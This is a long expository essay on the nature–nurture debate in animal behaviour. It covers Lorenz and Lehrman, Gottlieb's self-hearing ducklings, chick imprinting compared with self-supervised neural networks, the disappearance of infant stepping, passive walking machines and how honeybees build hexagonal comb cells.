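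The tank was an analogy, and its parts don't match any known structure in the brain. It describes a procedure, which puts it at Marr's middle level. Lorenz's more controversial claim was about the causal source of behaviour. He accepted that animals learn, but he thought of behaviour as a chain of alternating fixed and learned links, and he held that experience never alters the fixed ones. An instinctive movement that improves as a young bird grows may simply be maturing, as an organ does. According to Brigandt, nearly everyone else who believed in instincts at the time thought that experience could modify them.

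Vacuum activities don't support this stronger claim. They show that a bird can make the movement without its usual trigger, but the bird might still have needed earlier experience to develop the movement.

### Lehrman's objection and Lorenz's reply

Ethologists tested the role of earlier experience with the *deprivation experiment*, in which they reared an animal without one kind of experience and watched whether a behaviour still appeared. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a student of Lorenz, raised squirrels on liquid food in cages with no soil. When the squirrels were adults, he gave them nuts for the first time. They carried the nuts to a corner, scratched at the bare floor, pushed the nuts down with their snouts and made covering movements with their paws, although there was nothing to cover them with. They can't have learned this from burying nuts or from watching other squirrels do it.

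In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman, whose doctoral adviser T. C. Schneirla was already a rival of Lorenz, published a critique of Lorenz's theory of instinct. *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) recounts how the critique exposed a gulf between the two fields studying animal behaviour. A small conference met in Paris the following year to discuss instinct.

Lehrman's main objection to the deprivation experiment was that an animal isolated from its own kind still feels its own weight, moves its limbs, eats, and handles whatever is in the cage. Any of these experiences may contribute to a behaviour that looks unrelated to them. He cited Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched chick embryos through windows in the eggshell. The embryo's head rests on its chest, and from about the third day the heartbeat moves it up and down. Later the embryo bends its head actively when something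 touches it, then opens and closes its bill as it nods, and then swallows the fluid that this forces into its throat. A newly hatched chick that pecks at the ground has therefore already spent many days making movements similar to parts of a peck.

Lehrman also objected to the word "innate" itself. People who call a behaviour innate mean that it appears without a certain kind of learning, but they have not identified how it develops. Anyone who accepts the word as an explanation has no reason to follow Kuo in looking inside the egg.

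If a behaviour still appears in a deprivation experiment, the withheld experience wasn't necessary, but a behaviour that fails to appear may be missing for several reasons. Lehrman cited an experiment by Bernard Riess, who reared rats with nothing they could pick up or carry. He gave them powdered food, and their droppings fell through the floor. When he later put them in a test cage with strips of paper, they didn't build nests, which suggested that rats need practice in carrying things. Eibl-Eibesfeldt repeated the experiment but gave the rats nesting material in their home cages, and many of them built nests. He argued that Riess's rats had been too busy exploring the unfamiliar test cage.

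Lorenz answered at length in his 1965 book *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, where he recast the question in terms of information. Behaviour that suits an animal's surroundings must reflect facts about those surroundings, and he thought the animal could get this information only from genes shaped by natural selection or from learning. A male stickleback raised alone will attack a crude model fish with a red underside, the mark of a rival male. If it could not have learned to recognise this mark from anything in the tank, including its own reflection in the glass, it must have inherited the information.

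This reply keeps the deprivation experiment workable, because the experimenter has to withhold only experience of the particular facts that the behaviour fits, rather than all experience, which is impossible. It also gave Lorenz an answer to Kuo. The heart moves the head of every bird embryo in much the same way, yet some species hatch ready to peck, while others gape for food or dabble in water. The heartbeat therefore can't explain why each species has the movement that suits its way of feeding.

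But if "innate" describes where a behaviour's fit to the world came from, as it does in this reply, the word no longer implies that the behaviour develops without experience or that different experience would leave it unchanged. Lehrman pointed out in 1970 that natural selection favours animals that end up behaving successfully, however that behaviour develops. An animal may inherit a tendency that works only because some experience is always available to it. Brigandt notes that Lorenz never gave up his sharp division between the innate and the learned. After 1965, though, he and Lehrman were largely answering different questions in Tinbergen's table, Lorenz about evolution and Lehrman about development in individual animals.

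### Ducklings that hear themselves

A mallard mother calls her ducklings out of the nest soon after they hatch, and they approach her call rather than another species' call. Ducklings hatched in an incubator show the same preference without having heard an adult duck, so a deprivation experiment that withheld only the mother would lead us to call the preference innate.

Gilbert Gottlieb, an American psychologist, noticed that ducklings start to peep before they hatch, so an embryo incubated away from its mother can still hear itself and its neighbours. To remove this experience, he operated on embryos shortly before hatching, coating their voice boxes to stop the membranes vibrating, and kept the silent ducklings away from others. After they hatched, he played two maternal calls at once from different loudspeakers and recorded which one each duckling approached.

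Gottlieb (1991) summarises the results in *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*. Mallard ducklings recognise their mother's call by its rate of four notes a second, give or take half a note. Wood ducklings attend to a fall in pitch at 1,200 hertz, give or take 200. The ducklings' own peeping contains the same features in an abstract form. Ducklings that had heard neither themselves nor their siblings did not show the usual highly selective response to their own species' call. Retellings sometimes report a stronger effect. *Developmental and dynamic systems*, a review, reports that the preference disappears, whereas Gottlieb's summary reports that it becomes less selective.

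It also matters which sounds the embryo hears. Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, found that mallard ducklings show the normal preference after hatching only if, as embryos, they heard their contact call, the peep they make when content, at four notes a second and with its normal variation. This need for specific sounds makes it unlikely that the operation, or silence alone, had caused general damage to the ducklings' hearing.

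Gottlieb then tried to give silent embryos a different preference. In *A comparison of malleable and critical periods of perceptual development* (1987), he played them the maternal call of either a chicken or a wood duck. When tested with only those two calls, they preferred the one they had heard. In the later experiments he added the mallard call as an alternative, and some silent ducklings still became attached to the call of another species, which he admits he had not believed was possible. Exposure to the normal contact call, however, made ducklings resistant to foreign calls.

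This is an interaction, because the effect of hearing a foreign mother before hatching depends on whether the duckling has also heard its own voice. An experimenter who studied only ducklings with normal voices might conclude that the preference was fixed.

Biologists often picture such steadiness as a ball rolling down a valley that always brings it back to the same path, an image from the geneticist C. H. Waddington. Waddington thought that genes shaped the valley, but Gottlieb argues that ordinary experience can help to shape it too. He describes development as influences running in both directions between genes, nerve activity, behaviour and environment. He also draws a strong conclusion about norms of reaction, that nobody can predict how an animal would develop in a new environment without raising one there. His experiments with ducklings show that unexpected outcomes occur, but not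 that they are common. Such outcomes are not confined to ducks, since *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching behaviour of domestic chickens* reports that some sounds birds hear in the egg alter their later responses to quite different calls.

Lehrman was clearly right that an animal isolated from its mother can still have relevant experience. Lorenz's question about information is harder to settle here, because the duckling makes the necessary sound itself. It presumably peeps at about four notes a second because of how its body and nervous system have developed, and evolution may well have tuned the peep and the mother's call to each other. In that case the mallard inherits a voice that supplies the experience on which its preference depends. Calling the preference either innate or learned would leave out half of this explanation.

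### Chicks and networks in the same chambers

Lorenz's 1965 reply depended on knowing that the animal's surroundings did not contain the information in question. The ducklings show that this is easy to get wrong. One way to check is to give a learning program the same surroundings and see what information it can extract from them.

The psychologist Justin Wood had already carried out a suitable animal experiment, published in 2013. It used *imprinting*, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to a conspicuous thing it sees early on. Pandey, Lee and colleagues describe the procedure in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024). Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and, wearing night-vision goggles, moved each one to its own white chamber, 66 centimetres long and 42 wide. Two walls were screens. For the first week, the only object each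 chick saw was a virtual shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds on one of the screens.

In the second week one screen showed this object and the other an unfamiliar one. Cameras recorded which screen the chick spent more time beside. The familiar object appeared over 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and Wood repeated each range 14 times. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that the unfamiliar object had the same size and colour as the familiar one, and always appeared from the angle at which the chick had seen its own object. This made the task difficult because, compared pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object usually looked more like what the chick remembered than the familiar object did. Of the 23 chicks that Pak and colleagues analysed, 87 per cent still recognised their object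 across the new views.

Wood concluded at the time that newborn brains already have the machinery to recognise objects from any angle. His reasoning resembled Lorenz's. A chick that has seen an object only from within a 60-degree range seems to have had no chance to learn what it looks like from other angles.

To test this, Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated agent wandered around the chamber, looking at the screen and turning its head, while a camera on its head recorded images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used 10,000 of these images from each of the four rearing conditions (two objects, each seen from the front or the side) to train *convolutional networks*, which detect the same small patterns in every part of an image. The training was *self-supervised*, meaning that it used no labels for what the images showed. One method, called SimCLR,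 makes two altered copies of an image, for example by blurring one and changing the colours of the other, and adjusts the weights so that the network responds similarly to the two copies and differently to other images.

After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested whether a simple classifier could use the network's responses to tell the two objects apart. They trained the classifier on labelled images from 11 of the viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 68.5 to 82.6 per cent across the five training methods and was highest for SimCLR.

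The chicks had neither labels nor a classifier trained on 11 ranges of viewpoint, so the researchers also trained the classifier on a single range. Scores fell but stayed well above chance. In a stricter test without labels, they trained another program to redraw images of the familiar object from the network's responses, and checked whether it redrew new views of that object more accurately than views of the other one. It did for most of the networks they tried, though not for the largest of four transformers, a more recent type of network. The advantage was small. For the best of these networks, the reported statistics imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, a random image of the familiar object would be redrawn more accurately than a random image of the other about 57 times in 100. So the chamber contains usable information about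 the object's other sides, but the higher scores were partly due to the labels and extra viewpoints given to the classifier.

### What the architecture contributes

Pandey and colleagues also tested untrained networks. With random weights, a 10-layer convolutional network scored 60.1 per cent and a 34-layer one scored 76.1 per cent. Convolutional networks look for the same patterns everywhere in an image and combine them over larger and larger areas, which helps them recognise objects even before they have any experience. Training with SimCLR then helped the two networks by very different amounts.

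| Network | Untrained score | Trained score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 points |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 points |

In the equation for two causes, with the untrained 10-layer network as the baseline, adding layers raises the score by 16 points and training raises it by 28.8. Making both changes raises it by only 20.2, so the interaction is −24.6. Part of this is unavoidable, because the separate effects would add up to a score of 104.9 per cent and no network can score above 100. But an upper limit can only narrow the gap between the two networks, not reverse it, and the deeper network is better before training and worse afterwards. The researchers checked whether the deeper networks simply needed more images by training them on between 5,000 and 80,000, and the deeper networks still gained less.

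Whether the architecture or the experience explains a network's success therefore depends on the network. Most of the deep network's improvement over guessing is present before training, whereas most of the shallow network's improvement comes from its experience in the chamber.

The design of convolutional networks already assumes something about space, which might make them a poor test of whether chicks need inborn knowledge. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used transformers instead. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and learns which squares to relate to which, without assuming that neighbours belong together. The training rule made the network's responses more alike for images that came within about 300 milliseconds of one another and less alike for other images. After training on 80,000 images from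 the virtual chamber, most of these transformers did as well as the chicks or better, although convolutional networks with the same training rule did better still, by 7.3 points. The number of images was not excessive, since a newborn animal that sleeps half the time takes in about 430,000 on its first day, at a rough estimate of ten a second.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a general learning system "with no hardcoded knowledge of objects or space" is enough. This fairly describes the transformer's starting weights, which are random, but not its training rule. The rule treats two images as belonging together if one follows the other within a fraction of a second. This works because objects usually persist and move smoothly, so the rule already contains a useful, though very general, assumption about objects. The rule is inborn, as is the architecture, and the experiment shows that what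 is inborn can be less specific than Wood had supposed.

### Where the networks fall short

Unlike a network that classifies recorded images, a chick has to walk to the right screen. Pak and colleagues put networks in control of simulated bodies, let them move around the virtual chamber, and gave them the chicks' test. The 312 agents had the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each had one of three built-in forms of curiosity, which rewarded it for seeing things that were new or hard to predict. The agents received no reward for going to the object.

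| Measure | Chicks | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share that imprinted on the object | 100% | 37% |
| Average time beside the object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Share that recognised the object across new views | 87% | 5% |

A further 21 per cent of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the view they had grown up with. The agents also differed greatly from one another, while the chicks mostly behaved alike. Pak and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the parts of the network that handle memory, decisions and action. They doubt that it lies in the visual part, because similar networks learn to recognise the objects from recorded images. The reward may also have contributed, because it led the agents to seek novelty from the start, whereas imprinted chicks seek out what is familiar. If so, the agents lacked the chicks' inborn disposition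 to stay close to what they know.

In another experiment, some networks learned more than the chicks did. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* describes chicks whose only object was either a solid shape or a line drawing of one. Those that saw solid shapes learned to recognise them, but those that saw line drawings did not, even when the drawing turned through a full circle. Pandey, Wood and Wood repeated this with networks in *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*. The transformers also failed on line drawings, but the convolutional networks learned from them using the same time-based learning rule.

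So the convolutional networks were the worse model of a chick, even though they did better than the transformers in the original test. A high score on that test did not predict how a network would respond to a change in its rearing conditions. Also in the 2024 study, networks trained on video from head cameras worn by adults in their daily lives scored about as well at recognising the chicks' objects as networks trained in the virtual chamber. If two such different rearing conditions give similar scores, we can't learn much from the score about what any particular condition contributes.

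### Whether chicks need inborn knowledge of objects

In 2024 Pandey and colleagues withdrew Wood's original conclusion. They now hold that the newborn brain has powerful, general mechanisms for learning from sequences of images, and that there is no need to assume inborn features for recognising objects from any angle.

The network results remove the main argument for ready-made features. Wood's inference assumed that the chamber offered too little to learn from, but the networks learned from it. The results show only one way a chick could come to recognise its object, though, and a chick with ready-made features might get a similar score. The researchers say they don't know how far the chicks and the networks use the same procedure.

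They have better evidence than matching averages. The models that learned from time mostly did worse on the same views of the object as the chicks did. Except for the smallest transformer, these models' scores across the 12 ranges followed the chicks' average about as closely as individual chicks' scores did. Other rearing experiments give more direct evidence about the mechanism. When an object moves too fast or too jerkily during a chick's first days, the chick fails to form a normal picture of it and often can't recognise it from new angles. That is what we would expect if chicks learn by linking each view to the next. It is harder to explain if they hatch with the finished ability, unless the odd motion interferes with it in some other way.

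A chick's visual experience begins before hatching, when bursts of activity called *retinal waves* sweep across the retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves using settings derived from recordings of chicks, and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of them. Training again pulled together the representations of images from the same 300 milliseconds.

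The transformers were trained without any pictures of objects, yet they came to resemble newborn visual systems in several ways. Their early layers responded in an orderly way to lines at different angles. Their later layers grouped objects by shape, whereas untrained networks grouped them by colour. Units in later layers also drew on larger areas of the image. When the researchers shuffled the order of the images, none of this happened. The training rule and the order of the images depend on each other, because a rule that links neighbouring images can do nothing useful if neighbours are unrelated. The researchers did not try other learning rules, so the study doesn't show how many of these resemblances would appear with a different one.

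Pandey and colleagues argue that if adapting to the waves is enough to produce this structure, there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. This claim goes further than their experiment. They compared the transformers with general features of newborn brains, not with recordings from particular chicks, so the match is loose. More importantly, the waves come from the embryo's own retina rather than the outside world, much as a duckling produces its own peeping, and the simulated waves were modelled on those of real retinas. Genes that shape the retina could therefore help to organise the rest of the visual system through the waves the retina produces. The result counts against a detailed genetic plan for each layer, but Lorenz could still ask why a retina makes waves that are so useful to learn from.

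Samantha Wood, who took part in most of these studies, has since given the body a larger role. In a March 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Wood described perception and thinking as arising from general-purpose networks together with specialised bodies. A chick has its eyes, neck and legs before it has learned anything, and they determine which views it gets and in what order.

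## Experiments on bodies and materials

A chick's body affects how it moves as well as what it sees. It has weight, its joints bend only in certain ways and its legs swing like pendulums, so part of a movement may come from mechanics rather than the nervous system. To find out how large that part is, researchers have changed the load on babies' legs and built legs that have no nervous system. The same question arises about the materials animals build with, since the wax of a honeycomb might form hexagons without the bees shaping them.

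### Reflexes and rhythms

Jacques Loeb, a German-born physiologist, tried to explain animal behaviour without instincts or purposes. Around 1890 he borrowed the idea of a *tropism* from botany, where it means a plant's bending towards light. He argued that when light is stronger on one side of an animal, the muscles on its two sides pull unequally and turn it until both sides receive the same amount. Young caterpillars of the brown-tail moth climb to the tips of branches in spring, where the first buds open. When Loeb put some of them in a glass tube with light at one end and food at the other, they gathered at the lit end and starved.

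But caterpillars that had already eaten no longer moved towards the light, so even in this simple case the effect of the surroundings depended on the animal's state.

A tropism can explain which way an animal turns, but walking is a sequence of movements. Loeb and many others thought such sequences were chains of reflexes, in which each movement produces a sensation that sets off the next. For example, putting one foot down might trigger the other to lift. If they were right, an animal that received no sensation from its legs should be unable to step.

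In 1911 the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown tested whether stepping in cats depends on a chain of reflexes. He cut the spinal cord, so that the brain could not drive the hind legs, and cut the nerves that carry sensation from those legs. The muscles that bend and straighten the ankle still contracted in turn for a while. The spinal cord can therefore produce a rhythm without a chain of stimuli, and neuroscientists now call a circuit that does this a *central pattern generator*. The finding fits Lorenz's theory of instinct, in which energy builds up inside the animal, better than it fits the idea of a chain of reflexes. Sensation may still matter in ordinary walking, where the animal has to cope with uneven ground.

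### Why newborn stepping disappears

Newborn babies held upright with their feet on a table often make stepping movements, many months before they can walk. Lacquaniti, Ivanenko and colleagues (2017), in *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity*, attribute these movements mainly to the spinal cord and brainstem, because babies born without most of the brain make them too. The response is less automatic than the word "reflex" suggests. Teulier, Lee and Ulrich (2015), in *Early Gait Development in Human Infants*, report that 70 to 84 per cent of healthy newborns respond with step-like movements, but only about a quarter take a right and a left step in succession. Thelen, Fisher and colleagues (1982), in *Effects of body build and arousal on newborn infant stepping*, found that babies also take more steps when they are more aroused.

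At about two months the stepping disappears, and it returns only when the child is nearly ready to walk. The traditional explanation was that the growing cortex, the outer part of the brain, suppresses the reflex and later takes control of walking, but some observations did not fit this. In 1972 Philip Zelazo and colleagues reported that babies who practised stepping every day kept doing it and walked earlier. Esther Thelen and Donna Fisher noticed that babies who had stopped stepping still kicked when they lay on their backs, with the same joint movements and muscle activity as in stepping. It is hard to see why the cortex would suppress this pattern only when the baby was upright.

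Thelen suspected that the legs had become too heavy. Babies put on weight quickly in their first weeks, and more of it is fat than muscle. *Effects of support surface and optic flow on step-like movements* (Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2016) summarises three experiments that Thelen published with Fisher and Robyn Ridley-Johnson in 1984. Babies who gained the most weight between two and four weeks of age, both in total and relative to their length, tended to step less at four weeks. Adding weights to the legs of four-week-olds reduced their stepping. Babies stepped more when stood in a tank of water, which made their legs easier to lift.

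The link with weight gain is only a correlation, and babies who grow quickly might also differ in how their brains mature. The experiments with weights and water are better evidence because they changed the load within minutes, too fast for the brain to have matured or regressed. Maturation therefore can't be the whole explanation. For about thirty years, most researchers preferred Thelen's explanation.

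Barbu-Roth, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does Infant Stepping Disappear*, compared two-month-olds' stepping on a surface with their stepping in mid-air. In two experiments with 22 babies each, the babies stepped significantly more when an adult held them upright in the air than when their feet touched a surface, though the movements were similar. This counts against the heavy-legs account, because a leg too heavy to lift off a table should also be too heavy to lift in the air. The researchers noticed that when they lowered the babies onto the surface, the babies' legs often folded under them, and a baby that doesn't hold itself up on one leg can't step with the other.

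Anderson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 18 older babies, nine of whom could crawl. Each baby had six one-minute trials, three in the air and three on the floor, while a projector showed a checkerboard that stayed still, approached or receded. The pattern's movement had no significant effect. Averaging over the three patterns gives these numbers of step-like movements per minute:

| Babies | In the air | On the floor |
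|---|---|---|
| Not yet crawling | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Crawling | 11.0 | 9.8 |

The effect of the floor depends on whether the baby can crawl, so the two interact. But the explanation for the two-month-olds doesn't apply to the older babies. All but one of the older babies who couldn't yet crawl straightened their legs on the floor and supported their weight while an adult helped them balance. They seemed to freeze in that position. Anderson and colleagues suggest that contact with the floor made both legs stiffen, which helps a baby learn to stand but hinders stepping. If they are right, the floor reduces stepping at both ages for nearly opposite reasons.

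This second explanation is speculative. The crawlers were on average two and a half months older than the others, so age rather than crawling may explain the difference. Nobody weighed the babies. Individual counts also varied widely. In one condition, one crawler made 65 step-like movements, more than half of the total for all nine. The researchers analysed the square roots of the counts, which reduces the influence of extreme counts but doesn't remove it.

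The experiments with weights and water still show that load affects stepping on a surface, although the simple claim that babies stop stepping because they can't lift their legs no longer holds. Barbu-Roth and her colleagues suggest that extra body weight may make it harder for a baby to stand on one leg, even if it can lift the other. That would explain the link between weight gain and stepping, and the effect of water, which carries part of the body's weight. It explains less easily the effect of added weights, which act mainly on the leg the baby is trying to lift. Babies may have difficulty both standing on one leg and lifting the other.

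Other researchers still use a version of Thelen's account. Dumuids-Vernet, Forma and colleagues (2023), in *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants*, hold that the heavy legs hide the stepping pattern, which never goes away. They also report that sights, smells and sounds can start or alter newborn stepping, so the brain, which processes them, is involved too. Surroundings also affect stepping from the start. In *Can Optic Flow Further Stimulate Treadmill-Elicited Stepping in Newborns?*, Barbu-Roth, Siekerman and colleagues report that three-day-olds take more forward steps on a moving treadmill belt than on a still one. Seven-month-olds, who no longer step on a table, step readily on a treadmill.

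The load on the legs may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a four-week-old will step more in water than out of it. To predict whether a baby of any age will step, we also need to know what its feet are touching and how it responds to that contact.

### Machines that walk without control

Teulier and colleagues describe how babies on a treadmill respond when the belt speeds up: they mainly shorten the time that each foot spends on it. The forward swing of the leg changes little. Its timing depends largely on gravity and the length of the leg, so the muscles don't have to control every part of a step.

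In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that take this much further. They walk steadily down a gentle slope with no computer and nothing driving their hips or knees. He began his analysis with a simpler object, a wheel with spokes but no rim. As it rolls downhill, it pivots over one spoke until the next one lands, much as a walker pivots over one foot and then the other.

Suppose that all the wheel's mass is at the hub, the spokes have length L, and the angle between neighbouring spokes is A. The wheel then advances a distance d = 2L × sin(A/2) with each step. When a spoke lands, the hub has to change direction, and it keeps only the part of its velocity that is at right angles to the new spoke:

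speed after landing = speed before landing × cos A

Before the next landing, the hub descends by d × sin(slope) and gains speed. If v is its speed just before a landing, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then

next v² = v² × cos²A + 2g × d × sin(slope)

The wheel settles where the gain balances the loss:

steady v² = 2g × d × sin(slope) / sin²A

A wheel with spokes one metre long and 40 degrees apart, on a slope of 3 degrees, has a steady speed of 1.3 metres per second. Each step removes about 41 per cent of the gap between v² and its steady value. If a push makes the wheel move at 2 metres per second at its first landing, it will be moving at 1.36 metres per second five steps later.

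The wheel's mass doesn't appear in the result, so a heavy wheel and a light one of the same shape end up at the same speed. The strength of the push stops mattering after a few steps, as long as it was enough to get the wheel going. In Woodward's terms, both are conditionally irrelevant to the long-run speed, given the shape and the slope. But this holds only over a limited range. On a slope of 2 degrees, the same wheel loses so much speed at each landing that it eventually can't get over the next spoke and stops.

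A machine with two legs also has to swing one leg forward in time to land on it. In a good design the leg swings by itself, as a pendulum. In 2001 Steven Collins, Martijn Wisse and Andy Ruina built a machine with knees and swinging arms that walked down a slope much like a person. Collins, Ruina and others later added small motors to such machines so that they could walk on level ground. One of them used about as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a person does.

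Mechanics comes close to fully explaining how a machine without motors walks down the right slope. The machine has no nervous system to describe. One level of explanation is enough here, but it must include two causes, the slope and the design of the body. Most objects placed on a slope slide, roll or fall over. These machines walk because engineers chose suitable leg lengths, mass distribution and foot curvature. They can't start by themselves, turn or climb, and a modest bump can knock them over.

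Lacquaniti and colleagues explain that people walk partly like a pendulum. The body slows as it rises over the standing leg and speeds up as it falls, so some of its energy alternates between kinetic and potential. At the best walking speed, this saves about 65 per cent of the mechanical work otherwise needed to move the body's centre of mass. The muscles supply the rest, even on level ground. Toddlers benefit much less at first. Their bodies rise and fall irregularly, and they save energy as well as adults do only at around two years of age, after months of practice. Having two legs that can swing in the right way is therefore not enough for a child to walk efficiently.

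Mechanics is better at predicting how fast people will walk. Walkers of different sizes tend to move alike when they have the same *Froude number*, which is speed² / (g × leg length). People walk most efficiently at a value of about 0.25. For legs 0.9 metres long, that is about 5.3 kilometres per hour on Earth and 2.1 on the Moon. In theory, people cannot walk above a value of 1, because gravity is too weak to keep the body on its curved path over the foot. But running takes less energy than walking above about 0.5. People also walk most efficiently at a lower value on stilts than without them, so the proportions of the leg matter as well as its length.

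### Whether wax forms hexagons by itself

Legs produce some of the motion of walking without help from the nervous system. A more extreme possibility is that honeybees don't have to make hexagons because the wax forms them on its own. The cells in a finished comb are close to regular hexagons, with corners of about 120 degrees. Bees might inherit a routine for building walls at that angle, which would be an instinct much like those Lorenz described. But soap films also meet at 120 degrees, because three films that meet along a line pull on it equally, and three equal pulls balance only at that angle.

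Pirk, Hepburn and colleagues (2004), in *Honeybee combs*, argued on this basis that bees heat themselves and the wax flows around them into shape, so the bees neither measure nor construct hexagons. In 2013 the engineer Bhushan Karihaloo and two colleagues found new support for the idea when they interrupted bees at work and photographed the comb. The newest cells were round, while older ones were rounded hexagons. They argued that the bees' heat lets the wax flow where cells touch, and that surface tension then straightens the walls. Live Science's *Honeycombs' Surprising Secret Revealed* reports their calculation that this would take 6 seconds if the bees warmed the whole cell and 36 if they warmed only the points of contact. A summary in Physics Today, *Honeycomb hexagonal shape appears to be natural, not designed* (2013), went further and described the cells as "shaped purely by surface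 tension".

The photographs show that the cells change shape, but they don't identify the cause, because bees were working on the comb in the meantime. The calculation shows that surface tension could reshape the cells if the wax were soft enough. Bauer and Bienefeld (2013), in *Hexagonal comb cells of honeybees are not produced via a liquid equilibrium process*, measured the wax temperature with heat-sensitive cameras. While bees were building hexagonal cells, the wax was between 33.6 and 37.6 °C, below the 40 °C assumed in the flow account. The videos also showed bees working the wax with their antennae, jaws and legs in a regular sequence. Some bees warmed the wax, which may make it easier for them to shape.

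A gap of a few degrees might not seem decisive, since beeswax begins to melt very near the temperatures Bauer and Bienefeld measured, as Nazzi (2016) points out in *The hexagonal shape of the honeycomb cells depends on the construction behavior of bees*. Oeder and Schwabe (2017), in *Evidence that no liquid equilibrium process is involved*, give a stronger argument against melting. Wax would have to be close to its melting point to flow fast enough, and at that temperature the cells would collapse. Räz (2020), in *The Silent Hexagon*, notes that Oriental hornets build regular hexagonal combs from gravel and fibres mixed with saliva, a material that melts only above 100 °C. Some insects therefore make hexagons without melting their building material, though this doesn't prove that honeybees do.

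Hexagonal cells save wax because they need about 7 per cent less wall than square cells of equal area. In Tinbergen's scheme, this may explain what use the shape is, but not how bees produce it. Räz argues that we can't infer which process led to a shape from the fact that it is the most economical. The mathematician László Fejes Tóth also proved in 1964 that the bees' design isn't the best possible, since a different shape at the closed end of each cell would save a little wax, less than 0.35 per cent of the area of a cell's opening.

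The physicists Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan later made a double layer of soap bubbles between glass plates. When the foam was dry, the bubbles took on Fejes Tóth's design, and when the physicists added liquid, the bubbles switched to the bees' design. A liquid can therefore produce the shape of a real comb, but the temperatures suggest that wax in a hive doesn't behave like that liquid.

Even if surface tension did straighten the walls, the bees would have to arrange the cells first. Nazzi looked for mistakes in natural combs and found that a cell has as many sides as it has neighbours, so only a cell with six neighbours becomes a hexagon. To explain why most cells have six, he proposed that a bee starts a new cell in the groove between two existing ones. In a simple computer simulation, this rule produced staggered rows, in which each cell touches six others. When he let new cells start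 anywhere along the edge, the simulation produced a grid of aligned cells.

### Changing the building site

Nazzi took photographs and disturbed the bees as little as possible. Other researchers have changed the surface the bees build on. Beekeepers often give bees a *foundation*, a sheet with a pattern of low ridges on which the bees raise their walls. An experimenter can print foundations with unusual patterns to find out whether bees follow the ridges, rebuild them or do something else.

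For *Honeybees adapt to a range of comb cell sizes* (2025), Gharooni-Fard, Kavaraganahalli Prasanna and colleagues made plastic foundations with hexagons from half to four times the area of a normal worker cell. They placed 50 foundations in ten colonies and X-rayed pieces of the finished combs.

| Printed area, relative to normal | What the bees did |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Filled most of the printed cells with wax and built new ones on top |
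| 0.75 | Merged some cells, ending up with cells of 1.09 times normal area on average |
| 1 to 2 | Followed the pattern, generally tilting larger cells more |
| 3 | Built a second layer with cells of 0.94 times normal area |
| 4 | Built no consistent pattern |

In the 0.75 case, each printed cell had three quarters of the normal area, so covering a quarter of them would leave exactly enough room for the rest to be normal size. The bees covered 24 per cent. The physics of warm wax does not explain why cells should return to that size, so some measure of it must come from the bees, probably from their bodies. Nazzi had found that cell diameters vary by about 2 per cent within a comb, similar to the variation in bees' antennae.

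Those foundations were still hexagonal. In *Honeybee adaptability to square comb foundation* (March 2026), Shima, Hayashi and colleagues reported how bees respond to square ones. They cast wax sheets with squares 2.4, 4.0 or 6.0 millimetres across, arranged either in staggered rows like bricks or in a grid.

The bees tore down the ridges of the two smaller sizes and built ordinary hexagonal cells in their place. They accepted the 6.0-millimetre squares, which are slightly wider than a normal cell (5.2 millimetres between opposite walls). As the walls rose, the bees curved them inwards, especially at the corners, so the cells became round. On the brick pattern, each cell had six neighbours, as in a normal comb, but neighbouring cells shared hardly any wall and had wasted space between them. On the grid pattern, the rounded cells stayed in square rows, with small bowls of wax where four corners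 met.

Shima and colleagues infer that bees pay most attention to the distance between opposite walls. This fits the results for all three sizes, though they used only one colony and don't know where between 4.0 and 6.0 millimetres the switch occurs. Bees don't always build hexagonal comb, and will complete a square arrangement if the existing ridges are far enough apart to work with. The final shape depends on both the bees' own preference and the existing ridges, and an experimenter who had tried only the small squares would have missed the ridges' effect.

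### A rule for sharing space

An instinct to build at 120 degrees could still be part of the explanation, if bees gave it up only when the foundation left them no choice. In October 2026 Gallo, Bridges and colleagues, in *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space*, described experiments that test this more directly. They propose that each bee tries to make a round cell of a certain size. Where cells touch, bees working on either side push and rebuild the shared wall until the cells have about equal shares of the space around each corner:

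angle for each cell = available angle / number of cells that share it

In the middle of a comb, three cells meet at each corner and share 360 degrees, so each gets 120. If two cells meet against a straight barrier, they share only 180 degrees, so each should get 90. A bee with a fixed instinct for 120-degree corners would have no reason to make a right angle there.

The researchers fixed strips of wax to small wax sheets and let bees build against them. They measured the larger of the two angles beside the wall between neighbouring cells. It averaged 95 degrees at a wax strip and 94 at the wooden frame of the hive. These figures fit the prediction of 90 better than they seem to. The two angles add up to about 180, so the larger one can't average less than about 90. The wall was typically about 4 degrees from an equal split.

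As the bees went on building, they wore away the wax strip from both sides, and a third cell joined the corner. The larger angle then averaged 124 degrees, close to the expected 120 if we again allow for the bias from measuring only the larger angle. This is the most telling result, because the bees had already made a right angle and then changed it. An instinct for a fixed angle would not explain the right angle or the change.

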